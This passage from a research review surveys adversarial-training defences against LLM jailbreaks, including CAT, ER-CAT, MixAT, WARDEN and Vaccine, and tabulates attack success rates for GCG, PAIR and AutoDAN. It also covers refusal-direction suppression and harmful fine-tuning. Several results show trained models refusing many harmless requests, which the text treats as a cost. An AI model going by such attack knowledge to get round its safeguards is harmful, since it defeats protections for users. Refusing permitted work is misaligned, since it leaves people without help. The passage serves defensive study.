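It isn't obvious why this training should stop jailbreaks. If the embeddings of two tokens have equal length and are at right angles, the distance between them is 1.41 times that length. That is about 28 times the limit CAT used for Mistral, which was 0.05 times the embedding length. The perturbed embeddings therefore stay close to the original tokens, and the same mismatch arose between norm bounds and word substitutions in classifiers. GCG also adds new tokens to the request instead of changing the existing ones.

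One possible explanation is that both kinds of attack succeed by putting the later layers into the same state, one that leads to compliance instead of refusal. Training that makes this state harder to reach from perturbed embeddings could also make it harder to reach from a prompt. Casper and colleagues reason similarly about hidden states, but this explanation holds only if real attacks push the hidden states in directions the training has covered.

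Xhonneux and colleagues found that, among versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, the loss under an embedding attack correlated strongly with the loss under GCG (correlation 0.99, p = 0.0075). These values are consistent with a sample of only four models, and the correlation may not hold for other models or types of training.

#### A theory from in-context learning

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves a result for a much simpler problem. The prompt contains N pairs of a vector x and a number y that depends linearly on x, followed by another x whose y the model must predict. This is in-context learning, which means that the model infers the task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights.

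The model is a linear transformer, which has a single attention operation without the usual softmax. It first multiplies every x by an embedding matrix. Training perturbs the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker changes the original vectors of the last M examples by up to ρ each. The theorem says that, apart from constant factors, the error under attack is at most

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴)/(σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

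where the σs are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. A larger ε makes the fraction smaller. Training on perturbed embeddings can therefore limit the damage from perturbed inputs, at least in this model.

The proof assumes that the embedding has no more dimensions than the input, that the weights start from a special arrangement, and that training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a more robust model. The embedding matrix is also learned, so its singular values may change with ε.

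Small perturbations barely affect the limit. Suppose there are two singular values, both equal to 1, and Mρ²/N² is also 1. Without its constants, the formula gives 4/(1 + ε⁴), which is 4 without perturbations, 3.9996 at ε = 0.1, 2 at ε = 1, and 0.24 at ε = 2. Fu and Wang used ε = 0.05 in their experiments on real models. The theorem predicts almost no benefit from perturbations that small unless the smallest singular value is also tiny.

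At the other extreme, if the embedding matrix stays fixed, a very large ε pushes the model's prediction towards zero whatever the prompt. An attacker can't influence such a model, but it is useless, like a chat model that refuses every request. The theorem covers only error under attack, so it can't be used to tell whether a model stays useful.

The theory differs from practice most in its attacker, who makes small changes to continuous vectors, while a person writing a jailbreak replaces or adds whole tokens. Fu and Wang point out that looking up a token's embedding is also a matrix multiplication, if each token is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. But replacing a token in that representation is never a small change, because it always moves the vector a distance of about 1.41.

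#### A test of the theory on real models

The theorem suggests that neither very large nor very small singular values are good for robustness. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values to CAT, and called the result ER-CAT. They tested both methods on 100 harmful requests with five attempts each, and measured usefulness with AlpacaEval's win rate, adjusted for answer length.

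| Model | Training | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Original | 84.6% | 64.4% | 76.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | CAT | 12.6% | 7.8% | 36.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | ER-CAT | 16.4% | 16.0% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 74.6% | 56.0% | 91.0% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 7.4% | 12.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B | ER-CAT | 7.6% | 16.2% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2 7B | Original | 41.0% | 24.2% | 86.7% |
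| Llama-2 7B | CAT | 23.6% | 13.4% | 67.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | ER-CAT | 15.6% | 4.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Original | 11.2% | 41.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | CAT | 3.4% | 5.0% | 45.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | ER-CAT | 2.4% | 3.8% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 71.2% | 46.2% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CAT | 20.6% | 15.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ER-CAT | 16.8% | 13.6% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 41.8% | 21.0% | 64.0% |
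| Gemma 2B | CAT | 18.0% | 4.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2B | ER-CAT | 16.0% | 3.6% | 40.4% |

CAT protected every model against both attacks but made all of them much less useful, lowering their win rates by 14 to 75 points. Mistral's win rate fell the most, from 91% to 16%, a loss that multiple-choice tests probably would not have shown.

Vicuna was much more useful after training with ER-CAT than with CAT, and Mistral was somewhat more useful, but Llama-3.1 was less useful. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new penalty, because ER-CAT also gave the adversarial loss only a fifth of the weight it had in CAT, which alone could preserve usefulness. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect, which Fu and Wang found surprising. These experiments therefore give the theory little support.

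### Combining vectors with real attacks

MixAT (Dékány et al., 2025) trains on altered prompts as well as embedding perturbations, which may miss some of the effects of real prompts. Its training data includes paraphrases of the harmful requests. It adds only some discrete attacks, which keeps its running time close to CAT's.

In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) tested released versions of CAT and MixAT, and a version of CAT they trained themselves with the public code. The average attack success in the table covers unaltered harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. Usefulness is the average of three multiple-choice scores and the share of harmless requests answered.

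| Model | Training | GCG success | Average attack success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 77.5% | 85.6% | 79.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT, released | 15% | 5% | 78.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT, retrained | 22.5% | 7.5% | 76.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT, released | 0% | 1.3% | 79.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | Original | 10% | 5% | 84.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | CAT, released | 2.5% | 1.3% | 79.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | CAT, retrained | 22.5% | 6.3% | 83.6 |
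| Llama-3 8B | MixAT, released | 12.5% | 3.1% | 80.7 |

On Zephyr, MixAT was safer and more useful than either version of CAT. On Llama-3, it was safer than the retrained CAT but not the released one. The two versions of CAT differ about as much as either does from MixAT, and each attack covered only 40 requests, so only the Zephyr results favour MixAT at all clearly. Those results don't show whether the benefit came from attacking the prompts or simply from training on more varied wordings. In Altinisik and colleagues' experiments on classifiers, back-translation gave good protection without any attack.

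### Harder and more varied perturbations

Two groups kept the training on vectors but changed which failures it concentrates on. Zhang and colleagues noticed that CAT and CAPO average the loss over all harmful examples, so a few serious failures can disappear among many easy cases. Their method, WARDEN, gives harder examples more weight by minimising

τ · log [average of exp(L/τ)]

plus a term that depends on τ but not directly on the model. L is the loss on one perturbed example. This comes from an information-theoretic problem in which an imaginary opponent may reweight the examples, but only within a limit on the KL divergence from equal weights.

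Suppose two examples have losses of 1 and 3. With τ = 10, the formula gives about 2.05, close to their average of 2, and the harder example supplies 55% of the training signal. With τ = 1, it gives 2.43, and the harder example supplies 88%. WARDEN either learns τ along with the model's weights or calculates the best value at each update.

The version that calculates τ cut CAPO's average attack success on Mistral from 44.1% to 20.6%, while the share of harmless requests answered fell only from 97.5% to 95%. On Zephyr, it cut attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. With CAT on Llama-3, the version that learns τ cut attack success from 6.3% to 0%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues mention over-refusal as an occasional exception and discuss the Llama-3 case, but the drop in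 harmless requests answered was larger on Zephyr.

Chen and colleagues think targeted training falls short because its harmful answers are too similar. It repeatedly aims at a few prepared answers, while real jailbreaks can lead to many kinds of harmful response, including fiction, code and text in other languages. Some later methods replace the search with a fixed direction in the hidden states linked to refusal, but these mostly produce one kind of response, direct compliance.

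Their target-free version needs no harmful answers. It looks for several perturbations at an early layer that cause large changes at a later one:

1. Add each perturbation to the hidden states for a batch of harmful requests.
2. Measure how far it moves the later hidden states, on average over the batch.
3. Put these average movements side by side as the columns of a matrix.
4. Adjust the perturbations to increase the sum of the matrix's singular values.

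The sum is larger when the movements are long and point in different directions. Two movements of length 1 give a sum of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. Averaging over the batch favours perturbations that have the same effect on many requests. The trainer then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under every perturbation, while a KL penalty keeps its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

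Chen and colleagues report better resistance to jailbreaks on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, without excessive refusals or a loss of general usefulness. They also found that the harmful answers varied more in meaning. However, the search rewards any large change, whether or not it leads to harm. A perturbation that makes the model write nonsense could therefore score well, and training against it would do little to help the model resist jailbreaks.

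### What latent training does to refusal

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-chat before and after untargeted latent adversarial training. They computed the difference in hidden states within each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then measured how many directions were needed to describe these differences. The top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance after latent training, compared with about 54% in the original model and about 49% after embedding-space training.

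The researchers had expected the perturbations to spread refusal over more directions, but its representation became more concentrated, which was a weakness against an attacker who can interfere with the hidden states. When the researchers suppressed refusal using each model's own representation of it, the model with latent training still refused 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for the model with embedding-space training. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance. When they used the original model's representation instead, the model with latent training resisted the attack better.

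This attacker needs the weights, so the result is weak evidence about jailbreaks through a chat window. But it shows that protection against small perturbations at layer 4 doesn't necessarily extend to larger changes throughout the network. Abbas and colleagues studied only one model, so other models may behave differently.

### Tests by other groups

The protection has sometimes been much weaker when other researchers tested it. Three papers give GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B before and after CAT.

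| Test | GCG before | GCG after | Measure of usefulness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | 42.5% | 5% | MMLU | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| Fu and Wang | 41.0% | 23.6% | Win rate | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, released model | 32.5% | 30% | Average of four tests | 68.5 | 65.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, retrained model | 32.5% | 32.5% | Average of four tests | 68.5 | 67.0 |

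Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAT stopped most of the attacks, but Zhang and colleagues found almost no effect, even with the released model. The tests used different requests and attack settings, and Fu and Wang trained fewer parts of the network. Still, a defence that works only under particular settings isn't reliable. In the same tests, CAT did much better on other models, including Zephyr and Mistral.

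Targeted latent training did well in a comparison by researchers proposing a competing defence. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's hidden states while it answers, without changing its weights. They tested four models on harmful requests combined with a range of jailbreaks. Their safety score measured how harmful the answers were, and their usefulness score combined knowledge, instruction-following and fluency.

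Targeted latent training reached a higher maximum safety score than Assogba and colleagues' method on three of the four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were about equally safe, but latent training made the model markedly less useful. The comparison somewhat favours latent training because it used about twice as much training data. Assogba and colleagues can also adjust the strength of their defence after training, whereas latent training fixes the balance between safety and usefulness.

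### Attackers who change the weights

All these methods assume that the attacker doesn't change the model's weights. Someone who can fine-tune the model may remove its refusals by training it on harmful examples. Vaccine (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) perturbs hidden states during safety training to make this harder. At each step, it runs the model once to find the small changes to the hidden states that would most increase the loss, then runs it again with those changes applied and updates the weights. This roughly doubles the computation. The perturbation imitates the shift in hidden states that later harmful fine-tuning would cause, so the model learns to keep giving safe answers despite it. However, the perturbation is limited in size, and an attacker who fine-tunes for longer can shift the hidden states further. Resistance to jailbreak prompts doesn't imply resistance to harmful fine-tuning,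 or the reverse, so each needs its own test.
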